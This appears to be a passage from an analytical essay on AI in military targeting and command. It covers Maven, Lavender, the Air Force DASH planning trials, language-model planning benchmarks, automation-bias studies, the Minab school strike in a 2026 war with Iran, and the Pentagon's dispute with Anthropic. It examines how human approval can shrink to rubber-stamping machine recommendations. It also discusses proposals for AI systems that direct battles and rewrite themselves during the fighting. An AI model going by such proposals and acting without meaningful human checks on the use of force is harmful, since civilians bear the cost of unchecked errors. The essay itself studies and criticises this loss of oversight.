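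Soldiers had previously used eight or nine separate systems to build the case for a target, copying information from one to another. Maven puts satellite images, radar, drone video and other intelligence on a single map. With three clicks, an operator can turn a point on the map into a formal detection. The detection then moves across a screen with a column for each stage of the targeting process. The software ranks the aircraft and weapons that could attack the target, an officer picks one, and the system sends the target for approval or, for some users, straight to the people who carry out the strike.

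By then the project, which had begun as a way to count cars, covered the whole process from seeing something to attacking it. American forces later used it in the 2026 war with Iran.

The best-known claim about how much labour Maven saves comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps began in 2020. Twenty soldiers using Maven reportedly handled as much targeting work as about 2,000 people had during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But this compares an exercise with a war. In an exercise, the staff aren't under attack, and the organisers can supply much of the information. The figure also measures how many targets the soldiers processed, not how many they got right. Some of the labour was probably saved by ending the copying of information between systems, which ordinary software could have done without AI.

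Automation also spread less widely than these claims suggest. SCSP, a group that campaigns for faster adoption of AI, complains in *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026) that American intelligence agencies still rely mainly on people to analyse images. It considers the technology mature and blames this reliance on slow adoption.

### Accurate about what?

Lucy Suchman, who had helped write the 1985 critique of Strategic Computing, turned to Maven in 2020. Its supporters said that automated analysis would be more accurate. In *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, Suchman replied that they had confused whether a weapon hits the object somebody has chosen with whether that object, or the person in it, is a lawful target. Hitting chosen objects more reliably does not help settle whether they are lawful targets.

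Under the laws of war, attackers must distinguish combatants from civilians. Suppose software recognises white pickup trucks with 99% accuracy, but only one white pickup in fifty in a district belongs to fighters. Then 98% of the pickups it finds belong to other people, and training it on more labelled pictures of pickups would not change that. Suchman asked what could make a vehicle an "ISIS pickup truck", a phrase used in reporting on Maven, and what the project's 38 categories were.

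Analysts do have other evidence, such as where a truck has been and who its driver calls. Letitia Long, then head of the agency that analyses satellite images, argued that such activity can reveal enemies who look like everyone else. Suchman objected that a camera records only movement. Somebody still has to decide which movements are suspicious, and analysts who know little about a place may mistake ordinary life for a threat.

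She supported her case with the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's figures for 3,341 people killed by American drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2015. The Bureau identified 52 of them, or 1.6%, as high-value targets, 534 as civilians and another 190 as children, and could only list the remaining 2,565 as "other". These strikes came before Maven, and some of the "other" dead were surely fighters, so the figures don't measure AI's error rate. They do show that most of the dead were left unidentified even though the weapons were precise.

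The 2003 invasion of Iraq is an even clearer case. Marc Garlasco, who ran the Pentagon's targeting of senior Iraqi leaders, recommended fifty strikes. The bombs landed where they were meant to, but none killed its intended target, because the intelligence was wrong.

Maven's supporters had made their case before Suchman's article appeared. Weinbaum and Shanahan (2018), in *Intelligence in a Data-Driven Age*, accepted that collecting more data does not necessarily produce better intelligence. They argued that analysts often fail because the evidence is spread across separate systems and formats, and nobody can combine it in time. Software could do this and leave people free for "the hardest problems". On this view, deciding whether a target is lawful is one of those problems, and an analyst who no longer has to count cars has more time for it. In a 2019 briefing quoted by Huelss (2024) in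 *Transcending the fog of war*, Shanahan also said that combining people with AI "helps mitigate the chances of human mistakes".

This is a reasonable reply if commanders use the time saved for judgement, but they may instead ask the same analysts for more targets. Weinbaum and Shanahan themselves warned about over-reliance on technology, enemies who plant false data, and systems whose reasoning operators cannot follow. Huelss shares Johnson's concern about what the software leaves out. An analyst checking 110 flagged vehicles never looks at the other 9,890, one of which may be a school bus parked next to the target.

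Suchman went too far when she wrote that automating the analysis "can only serve to exacerbate" such operations. Some deadly mistakes are failures of recognition, and software could prevent one by noticing a child whom a tired analyst has missed, if someone then cancels the strike. She does show that a high score for recognising objects is not evidence that the resulting strikes are lawful.

### Israel's "human bottleneck"

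The Israeli version of the argument started from a shortage of targets. In 2021 an Israeli officer published *The Human-Machine Team* under the name Brigadier General Y.S. The Guardian identified him in 2024 as Yossi Sariel, then the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's main electronic intelligence unit. He described people as a "bottleneck" in both finding and approving new targets. He argued that no matter how many people an army assigned to the work, they could not produce enough targets for each day of a war.

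He proposed a machine that would rate people by combining many signs, such as being in a messaging group with a known militant or frequently changing phones or addresses. Such signs can be useful together, but many civilians also change address often when their homes are being bombed.

American analysts had received more video than they could watch. Sariel complained that analysts produced too few targets, but whether a number is too low depends on how many targets an army wants to attack. An army that plans 50 strikes a day has no shortage if its analysts can find 50 targets a day. Sariel assumed that an army needed more targets than its analysts were producing.

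Aviv Kochavi, Israel's former chief of staff, gave the best-known figures in a 2023 interview. He said the military had sometimes produced 50 targets a year in Gaza in the past, but that its new system produced 100 in a day during the fighting of May 2021, and Israel attacked half of them. That is about 730 times the earlier daily rate, but he was comparing a day of war with mostly peaceful years, when far fewer people would have been looking for targets. Early in the war that began in October 2023, the military said its targets division had identified more than 12,000 targets in Gaza.

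The journalist Yuval Abraham described the main systems in two investigations for +972 Magazine and Local Call. His reporting relied heavily on unnamed intelligence officers. The Gospel recommended buildings to attack. Lavender scored people on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The officers said that Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 people.

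According to Abraham's sources, staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found Lavender was correct about 90% of the time. Commanders then let officers adopt its lists without examining the underlying evidence. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man, and had added nothing except "a stamp of approval". If the 90% figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were wrongly marked. The figure also depended on who counted as belonging to Hamas. One source said the training data had included employees of the Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom he did not regard as fighters. Suchman had raised the same problem with Maven's categories.

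The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently to check that it met the requirements of international law and Israel's own rules. It has not published the records that would settle the matter. Both accounts could be partly true, since the rules may have required a proper examination that officers under pressure did not carry out. Both sides agree that software helped select targets and that a person formally approved them, but they disagree about how thoroughly that person checked them.

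### Where the queue goes

A series of tasks can go no faster than its slowest step. The table shows a hypothetical targeting staff before and after it automates the search for targets.

| Targets per hour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Staff or software can find | 10 | 200 |
| One officer can approve | 30 | 30 |
| Aircraft can attack | 40 | 40 |
| **Attacks carried out** | **10** | **30** |

The software finds targets twenty times faster, but the number of attacks only triples because the officer cannot keep up, and his backlog grows by 170 targets an hour. He used to wait for work, but now he looks like the cause of the delay, as the ship's crew did in the missile example.

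He can clear his queue by cutting each decision from two minutes to 18 seconds, but the aircraft can attack only 40 targets an hour. If he spends less than 90 seconds on each decision, targets will queue for aircraft instead. His commander could instead tell the staff to pass on only the 40 best-supported targets. Israel may also have had a surplus of targets, since by Kochavi's figures it attacked only half of those its system produced on that day in 2021.

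According to Abraham's sources, once Lavender could supply thousands of names, the queue moved to finding where those people were. The military then used another program to alert officers when a marked man entered his family home, they said, which moved the queue to the officers who had to approve the strikes. Twenty officers working ten-hour days could review 37,000 names in about a day at 20 seconds each, but would need three months at half an hour each.

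Maven's users set themselves a similar pace. By 2024 the stated goal of the Army's exercises was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. Divided evenly among twenty soldiers, that leaves 72 seconds for each decision, while a single commander who had to approve them all would have 3.6 seconds for each.

Extra approvals do not help much if everyone relies on the same information. During the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO's commander demanded 2,000 targets. The CIA proposed bombing a Yugoslav supply office, but analysts had only its street address, and when they estimated its position from outdated maps, they picked the Chinese embassy by mistake. The embassy had moved, but the military's database did not include its new address, and each reviewer relied on the checks before his own. The strike killed three Chinese journalists. An analyst had telephoned headquarters with doubts that night, but could not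 say precisely what was wrong.

Weinbaum and Shanahan ended their article by asking whether countries would slow their machines to the speed of human thought or refuse for fear of their rivals. Some evidence for slowing down comes from the air headquarters that ran the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where British and American officers took turns in charge. Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe, who studied its urgent strikes, found that the British reconsidered the risks more methodically than the Americans and many times stopped an operation from moving too fast. The British shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant civilian damage. The British also worked under stricter rules of engagement, so their slower pace may explain only part of this record.

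## AI in command staffs and in the war with Iran, 2023 to 2026

Once software could find targets faster than officers could approve them, another obvious task to automate was deciding which aircraft should attack, in what order and with what support. By 2024 American researchers were testing whether AI could draft these plans.

*Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024), from the Army Research Laboratory, states as assumptions that battles will become faster and more complex, and that machines will make decisions possible at speeds people cannot match. Its argument, like Adams's, is partly circular, because faster machines also speed up battles.

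McDowell and colleagues also gave a reason for caution that advocates of speed rarely mention. They think scattered units gain the shared understanding they need to act together when staffs repeat orders, discuss them in groups and restate them in other words. These steps can look like wasted time, and McDowell and colleagues think engineers often try to replace exactly these.

### The Air Force's planning sprints

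The best-publicised tests were three Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, which the US Air Force ran in Las Vegas in 2025. Programmers from companies and the Air Force built tools for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and assign weapons during a fight.

| | DASH 1 (April) | DASH 2 (summer) | DASH 3 (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Handle problems such as striking a target or refuelling aircraft | Match weapons to targets | Draft full courses of action |
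| People alone | Baseline run without AI | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes, 48% workable |
| With AI, or AI alone | Decisions 7 times faster | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Under a minute, 97% workable for the best tool |

Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes the first sprint, in which an American and Canadian staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. The second time, they dealt with twice as many problems and found three times as many valid solutions. The head of the programme said the machines made about as many errors as people did. Because the staff had AI only on their second attempt, practice may explain some of the gain. RAND's crews of the 1950s had multiplied their output with no new equipment. A second staff that used AI first would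 have helped to separate the effect of AI from that of practice.

In DASH 2, seven teams had two weeks to write software that chose the best available weapon for each target. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the software produced plans 400 times faster than people. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

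That is 300 solutions per problem. An officer who spent 30 seconds on each would need two and a half hours to read them, while the human crews took only 16 minutes to write three plans. The extra options are useful only if the software also ranks them, and then the software makes much of the decision.

Some of the plans were unusable. Robert Claude, a Space Force general on the project, said the mistakes were subtle. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* describes software that proposed infrared-guided weapons without properly considering the weather. The Department of War nevertheless said the software was about as accurate as people. It also said that in one case, a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. At 70%, 90 of every 300 solutions would be wrong, and it takes an expert to catch subtle errors.

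Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best tool in DASH 3 produced workable plans 97% of the time, against 48% for people from the United States, Canada and Britain. The software therefore had an advantage in the quality of its plans as well as in speed.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, told Breaking Defense why the comparison favoured the machines (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026). The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Most participants knew air operations, but some tasks involved electronic warfare or a drifting Navy ship. Participants also worked with unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data.

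The people and the AI tools both received about 20 pages of briefing documents, which the people often forgot or misremembered. "The computer does not forget," Ohlund said. This is evidence for the argument that people cannot handle the volume of information. But the company behind the best tool had first cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for its software, and the same preparation might have helped the people.

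The 97% figure is also for the best of several tools, and the published accounts do not include figures for the others. Weather, which the software had handled badly in DASH 2, was only partly simulated. People announced its effects manually, for example by declaring an airfield closed. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and drafting courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan.

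A later sprint included a crew led by a Space Force officer. Henley's official account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, describes the sprint as a success but gives no times or error rates, so it does not show whether the advantage held up on new problems.

### Language models on the staff

In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) had already used GPT-4 to plan an attack across a river in a military version of the video game StarCraft II. A commander described the mission, and within seconds the model proposed a strategy and gave an order to each of 16 units. The commander could then ask for changes. The paper reports that the model produced sound plans faster than an expert human did.

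The enemy units were mostly programmed to hold fixed positions at the crossings, which made the problem easier than a real battle. The scoring added 10 points for each enemy unit destroyed and subtracted 10 for each friendly unit lost. On that part of the score, destroying twelve units while losing ten earned 20 points, and destroying one while losing none earned only 10. Few commanders would rank those results the same way, which is why Wiener had worried about training machines on war games.

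The models have improved greatly since then. Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026), in *MA-Bench*, tested twenty of them on mission analysis, in which a staff works out what its orders require before anyone proposes a plan. Each model read ten to twelve documents about an invented crisis and wrote a brief of up to 3,000 words. Another model then checked the briefs against 1,257 requirements that planning experts had written for the ten scenarios. The best model got 62% of them right. The pooled results depended on where the answer was:

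| Where the answer was | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| In a single document | 58% |
| Spread across several documents | 49% |
| In no document, so the model had to infer it | 33% |

The models were especially weak at identifying the decisions a commander would face later and the information needed to make them. About six in ten failures were omissions, which are hard to catch because a brief that leaves out an important risk may contain no incorrect statements. To notice the gap, an officer must already know what belongs there, but an overloaded officer relies on the software to provide that knowledge.

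The benchmark includes no briefs by human staffs, so it does not show that people would do better. In DASH 3, people's plans were workable less than half the time, which is a reason not to assume they would. The experts who checked the benchmark's grading agreed only moderately, and newer models have appeared since the test.

*WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine AI models and found that they made much worse decisions in cities than in open country. When their side was heavily outnumbered or outclassed, they often withdrew too early or launched attacks that could not succeed. The smallest models did worst, but they can run on equipment at the front, so a unit would need them if the enemy cut its communications.

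A Brazilian Air Force trial of a small offline model shows the trade-off between speed and accuracy. In *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026), four analysts took an average of 26.5 minutes to answer ten questions on doctrine, and three of them answered all ten correctly. The system took 7.1 minutes and answered eight correctly. With so few people and questions, this is only a pilot study.

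Army units have found AI more useful for writing and sorting than for devising plans. Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) describes how Colonel Ryan Bell's brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used language models in an exercise in Louisiana in April 2026. AI helped the staff issue a first warning order in under half an hour. Battalions had their defensive plans ready 72 hours ahead, which gave them time to build obstacles and rehearse. The software also processed 25,000 reports from drones and troops in ten days, or about one every 35 seconds.

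Bell did not let the models propose courses of action, because he thought they did not really understand three-dimensional space. But he thought they could help test people's plans. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) also recommends this use, after an experiment at the Army's staff college.

The Modern War Institute describes another brigade, whose officers spent twelve hours planning a defence before using AI. Their lead planner then talked through the plan for twenty minutes, and within another half hour a program had turned the transcript into a draft order. The program saved hours of typing and formatting, but the officers had already done the thinking and reached the shared understanding that McDowell and colleagues wanted to protect.

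The order in which people and machines work may therefore matter a great deal. Wilcox and Metcalf (*AI Command and Staff*, 2026) watched a team at the US Army War College ask a language model for a plan early in a wargame. The plan ignored resource shortages. The players discovered this half an hour later, but one of them still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the mistake.

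In another exercise, on a Chinese cyberattack, neither the students nor the model raised the question of Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such systems cannot reason about unprecedented situations, though they call their evidence anecdotal. Two exercises with an older model cannot show that this is true of all language models, and AI has since solved open problems in mathematics. Their advice that people should think about a problem before consulting the machine does not depend on that conclusion.

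### Will officers follow bad advice?

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a more controlled test of automation bias. In May 2025 the researchers surveyed 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries, who were of similar age, had attended university and had taken the same test in 2022.

The participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds they had ten tries, with seven or ten seconds for each. The experiment then went as follows:

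1. The participant identified the aircraft.
2. An adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, gave an opinion that could be right or wrong.
3. The participant learned whether the adviser had completed extensive testing or was still in training.
4. The participant kept or changed the answer.

In some rounds, people received no advice. The main comparison covered the easier rounds with AI advice, in which people could check the answer themselves.

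| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of doing so when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to make an error by following the machine's advice. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, but whether the adviser was a person or an AI made little difference.

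Kahn and colleagues treat the last row as a sign of "algorithm aversion", or undue distrust of machines, and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias. The 44% probably overstates that distrust. It represents 229 rejections in 516 rounds for the cadets, and 516 is close to the number of easier rounds in which they would have received any AI advice. About half of that advice, or 258 pieces, would have been correct. If all 229 were real rejections, the cadets turned down nearly nine out of ten correct suggestions. More likely, many had already identified the aircraft correctly and had no reason to change their answers. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

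They think that military education, including West Point's courses on AI, may explain the cadets' better judgement. The study cannot prove this, because people who choose West Point may already differ from others, and the two surveys were three years apart. The cadets may also have been more skilled at the task, which helps people notice a machine's mistakes. During practice, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, about what guessing would give. However, the difference between the groups remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores.

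The experiment also left out much of what makes wartime decisions hard. Participants were not tired or under fire, and each judged ten aircraft, not hundreds of targets. The study could not test whether people fail to act when the machine raises no alarm. It shows that automation bias varies between groups and may respond to training, which makes it less inevitable than some critics suggest, but not how well a trained officer would check a list of real targets.

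### Operation Epic Fury

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used the Maven Smart System to manage its targets in the American campaign, Operation Epic Fury.

By then the system included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Palantir, which supplies Maven, had begun offering Claude to American defence agencies on classified networks in late 2024. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) cites Claude's military use as an example of the growing role of language models in planning. The Washington Post reported in March 2026 that during preparations for the war, Maven and Claude together had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

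Central Command said it had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Bloomberg report by Katrina Manson, write that Maven got information to senior commanders in minutes, which had once taken hours or days. They consider such software a key part of how the United States could attack thousands of targets in a short time.

In a planned campaign, staffs can prepare many of the first day's targets over weeks or months, so the pace of the strikes does not show how quickly decisions were made. Without a comparable campaign that did not use AI, nobody can say how many of the 1,000 strikes Maven made possible.

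Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, said in March that AI helped his staff sift large amounts of data, but that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when. By this account, a person formally approves each attack, but how much control this gives them depends on how long they have for each decision and whether they see the original evidence or only the software's summary. These questions became urgent after a strike on the first day of the war.

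### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and saw grounds to believe the American strike was a war crime. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) reports that at least 123 of the dead were children. President Donald Trump at first blamed Iran. In September the American military had still not officially accepted responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

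The best-supported cause of the Minab school strike is an outdated record of the site. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, explains that the site had changed but military intelligence had not adequately updated its information. The missiles went where their operators sent them, but the operators were mistaken about what was there.

The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October. Most of what is publicly known about the findings comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to officials involved in the review. According to Erfan's summary of that report, the officials blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan's headline puts the blame on AI alone, which the report does not support. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

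The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy had shown that such a mistake could happen without software. If Maven took the Minab site from a record that still described it as military, it repeated an existing error that a person working from the same record could also have repeated.

AI could still have made the strike more likely. According to Erfan, the military relied on Maven for work that had taken human analysts hours. If those analysts would have looked at a recent picture of the site, and nobody did after Maven took over the work, automation removed a check that could have saved the children. The review reportedly mentions overreliance, which suggests something like this happened, but only the full findings could show who checked what.

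*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that Minab exposed a familiar danger of partly autonomous warfare. General David Petraeus, a former head of Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Both could be right, since a person can make the final decision based on a recommendation that nobody has properly checked.

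The argument that humans are too slow cannot justify a quick decision here, because a school does not move and no missile was about to hit the people who chose the target. They were under pressure because Central Command had decided to attack a very large number of targets at once. The reported staffing cuts included the office responsible for protecting civilians. If the cuts left fewer people to check the targets, the Pentagon itself had widened the gap between the work required and what its staff could do.

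Central Command responded by tightening its procedures and using more AI to verify intelligence, The Yeshiva World reports. This may be a good use of the technology, because software can compare thousands of old records with recent images and flag the buildings that have changed. A false alarm would take an analyst a few minutes to check. But officers may assume that a target the software has not flagged is safe to attack, although a school can look much like an office from above.

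On 16 September, witnesses at a hearing in Washington told Congress that human approval might not be enough to keep AI-assisted decisions under human control. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) summarises their concern that the software may supply targets faster than people can confirm it has identified them correctly. Advocates of automation conclude from the same mismatch in speed that people should do less of the work, but the witnesses' warning implies that an armed force should approve targets only as fast as people can check them.

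### The strategy and the dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department now also calls itself the Department of War, issued an AI strategy that favoured speed. He wanted the armed forces to have the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. One of his main projects was to develop AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. He argued that moving too slowly was riskier than using AI that did not behave exactly as intended.

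The urgency of air defence does not justify adopting a new planning tool in 30 days instead of 90. The fear that China will gain an advantage by adopting AI sooner is a better reason, but whether it justifies the haste depends on how often new tools fail and how much harm the failures do.

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 definition, quoted in *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), covers weapons that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve each shot.

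The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts some human-supervised systems that defend ships or bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to respond to, which is where the speed version of the capacity argument is strongest. But software such as Maven doesn't count as an autonomous weapon under the directive as long as a person approves each target, even if that person does little more than agree.

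Hegseth's strategy also required contracts with AI companies to allow "any lawful use" of their products. This led to a dispute with Anthropic, which had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The company wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that autonomous weapons might one day prove essential to national defence, but that current AI was not reliable enough to run them. The Pentagon replied that it had no plans for either use. It objected to a private supplier setting conditions on lawful military operations, arguing that a commander could not depend on a tool that its maker might withhold. The two sides therefore disagreed more about who should set the limits than about what the armed forces should do next.

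On 27 February, the day before the attack on Iran, Trump ordered government agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth said he would declare the company a risk to the military supply chain, a label that can bar a supplier from defence work. Claude was still part of Maven when American forces attacked the next morning.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. In August a federal court in California found that one version of it was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold another version, issued under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October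 the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

The majority's reasoning points to a problem with automating command that SAGE's designers did not face. The Air Force could inspect and change SAGE's program, but an armed force that relies on a commercial language model depends on a company that can alter the model's behaviour, and neither the company nor the force fully understands how the model reaches its answers. The reasoning does not settle whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon.

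### The same worry as a reason for restraint

Some governments accept that people may lose control of machines but draw the opposite conclusion to Hegseth's. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a non-binding, American-led declaration on military AI. It says states should train people to understand what these systems can and cannot do and to reduce the risk of automation bias. This recommendation is at least consistent with the West Point results.

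In February 2026, at an international summit on military AI in Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration that people must remain responsible for AI-powered weapons. The United States and China did not sign.

In its draft text of May 2025, the United Nations group of government experts on autonomous weapons asked states to detect, correct or mitigate automation bias as much as possible. According to Hepworth and colleagues, the group has also moved from the phrase "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

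The newer wording can cover weapons as different as Phalanx and Maven, because it allows for different kinds of control when shooting down a missile six seconds away and when targeting a building on a map. It also allows each government to decide that very little control is appropriate. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block a stricter rule. Its task up to 2026 was to formulate elements of a possible agreement, so even if it had fully succeeded, governments would still have had to negotiate a treaty.

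Hepworth and colleagues, three of whom work at Australian universities, think control is the wrong goal for increasingly capable machines. They propose "meaningful human command", in which a commander sets the purpose, limits and acceptable risk and lets machines choose the method, much as officers delegate to subordinates. The commander would not have to approve every movement. But delegation between officers works partly because a junior officer understands what the commander wants and can be punished for ignoring it. An AI system might misread its instructions in ways no officer would, and punishing it would make little sense.

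British Prime Minister Andy Burnham extended the worry about human control beyond war. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, a statement of 30 November 2026 published by his office, he warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point and begin improving itself without human direction. He asked nations to agree that people must always keep control of the technology. To achieve this, he proposed an international "Manchester Compact", which Britain plans to pursue when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

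The compact is about AI in general, so it would not by itself set how long an officer must spend on a target. But Burnham wants it to include human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and the independent checks that the Biden-Xi statement on nuclear weapons lacked. After Minab, a duty to disclose incidents could have made the findings of the Pentagon's inquiry public, if the United States had accepted that duty and it had covered military operations.

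## Competing explanations of why the argument keeps returning

Officers made the capacity argument about radar plotting in the 1950s, missile defence in the 1980s, drone video in 2010 and whole campaigns in 2026. Each time, the armed forces looked to machines to close the gap between the workload and what people could handle, and a few years later someone reported a new gap. Some writers think the argument returns because the gap really is growing. Others attribute it to rivalry between states, the complexity that automation creates, or a belief that enough sensors and computers can bring war under control.

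### A real and growing gap

The Pentagon's usual answer to the gap is that people and AI should decide together, because each has abilities the other lacks and a team should outperform either alone. Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, reply in their essay *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* that a team also needs time to use its abilities. Adding a person to a very fast system may make it worse.

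They compare the problem to an episode of the television comedy *I Love Lucy* in which Lucy and a friend wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. As the belt speeds up, they stuff the ones they miss into their mouths and clothes. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster.

Hill and Gerras expect overloaded officers to hide their backlog in similar ways. They may bundle many small decisions into one approval or accept recommendations without checking them. They may also change the software's settings without permission so that it shows them less information or handles more cases itself. If software makes 600 recommendations an hour and an officer needs 30 seconds to examine each, he can examine only 120. If he approves them in bundles of five, all 600 will be recorded as approved by a person, but he will have spent only six seconds on each. His commander will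 see no backlog and may send him more recommendations.

Hill and Gerras conclude that weapons able to kill without human approval are probably inevitable. Their best evidence is the testimony of Israeli officers who used Lavender, one of whom complained that "the targets never end". This supports their account of how people behave under pressure, but it is a weak reason to remove those people from the decision, because the army could have slowed the flow of targets. Hill and Gerras assume that officers have little control over how quickly they must decide. That is true on a ship under missile attack, but much less true in an army working through a list of names.

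James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, predicts in *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that AI able to match people at every mental task will control the opening battles of a major war. He expects any country that keeps people in or on the loop to lose. Thousands of drone swarms would attack at once. AI agents at several levels of command would redirect them as losses mounted, and the software would rewrite itself during the fighting. Lacey would leave the decision to start a war to people, but he wants forces to be able to defend themselves without waiting for permission.

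People would do most of their work beforehand by writing the "commander's intent", which would be the only order the commander gives the system. This statement of what an operation should achieve is normally short, but Lacey expects it to grow to tens of thousands of pages, including moral limits that a human officer would understand without being told.

At two minutes a page, 30,000 pages would take 1,000 hours to read, or about six months of full-time work. Staff officers could divide up the text and use AI to help write it, as Lacey expects, but the commander would not know everything in his own order, so the volume problem would have moved from the battle to the planning.

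Commander's intent can be short today because subordinates work out the details. The US Army War College's *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* explains that mission command depends on competent subordinates who trust one another and share the commander's understanding. According to an article in War on the Rocks, people become accountable when they take up a post but AI agents do not, so the commander is responsible for every risk an agent takes.

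Lacey's evidence from current operations comes from the war with Iran. He writes that Maven made targeting five times faster and Claude made it another ten times faster, which made more than 13,000 strikes possible in 38 days. That is about 342 strikes a day. Twenty officers working ten hours a day could have spent 35 minutes on each. The staff may well have needed software to find and prepare so many targets, but at that average pace people could still have approved each strike carefully. They could not do so in a battle between millions of drones, if one ever takes place.

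A real gap between what human operators can do and what the task demands explains well why weapons such as Phalanx were automated, but it does not explain why those demands keep rising.

### Rivalry

One reason they rise is that armed forces speed up in response to each other. A simple game shows how this can happen even when both sides would prefer a slower pace. Two rivals, East and West, each choose whether to keep human review or automate. The numbers are invented:

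- If one side is faster, it gains 4 and the slower side loses 4. If both move at the same speed, neither gains.
- Each automated force adds a 2% chance of an accidental war that would cost each side 100. This is an expected cost of 2 to both sides.

West's result comes first in each cell:

| | East keeps review | East automates |
|---|---|---|
| **West keeps review** | 0, 0 | −6, 2 |
| **West automates** | 2, −6 | −4, −4 |

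If East keeps human review, West gets 2 by automating and 0 by keeping review. If East automates, West gets −4 by automating and −6 by keeping review. West is 2 better off automating in either case, and so is East. Both therefore automate and get −4, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both kept human review. Neither has miscalculated or needs to believe that the machines are safe. Afterwards, each can truthfully say that its people are too slow for the other side's machines.

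More generally, let A be the advantage of being faster and c the harm from accidents that each automated force causes to each side. A side gains by automating whenever A is greater than c, but if both automate, each ends up 2c worse off than if neither had.

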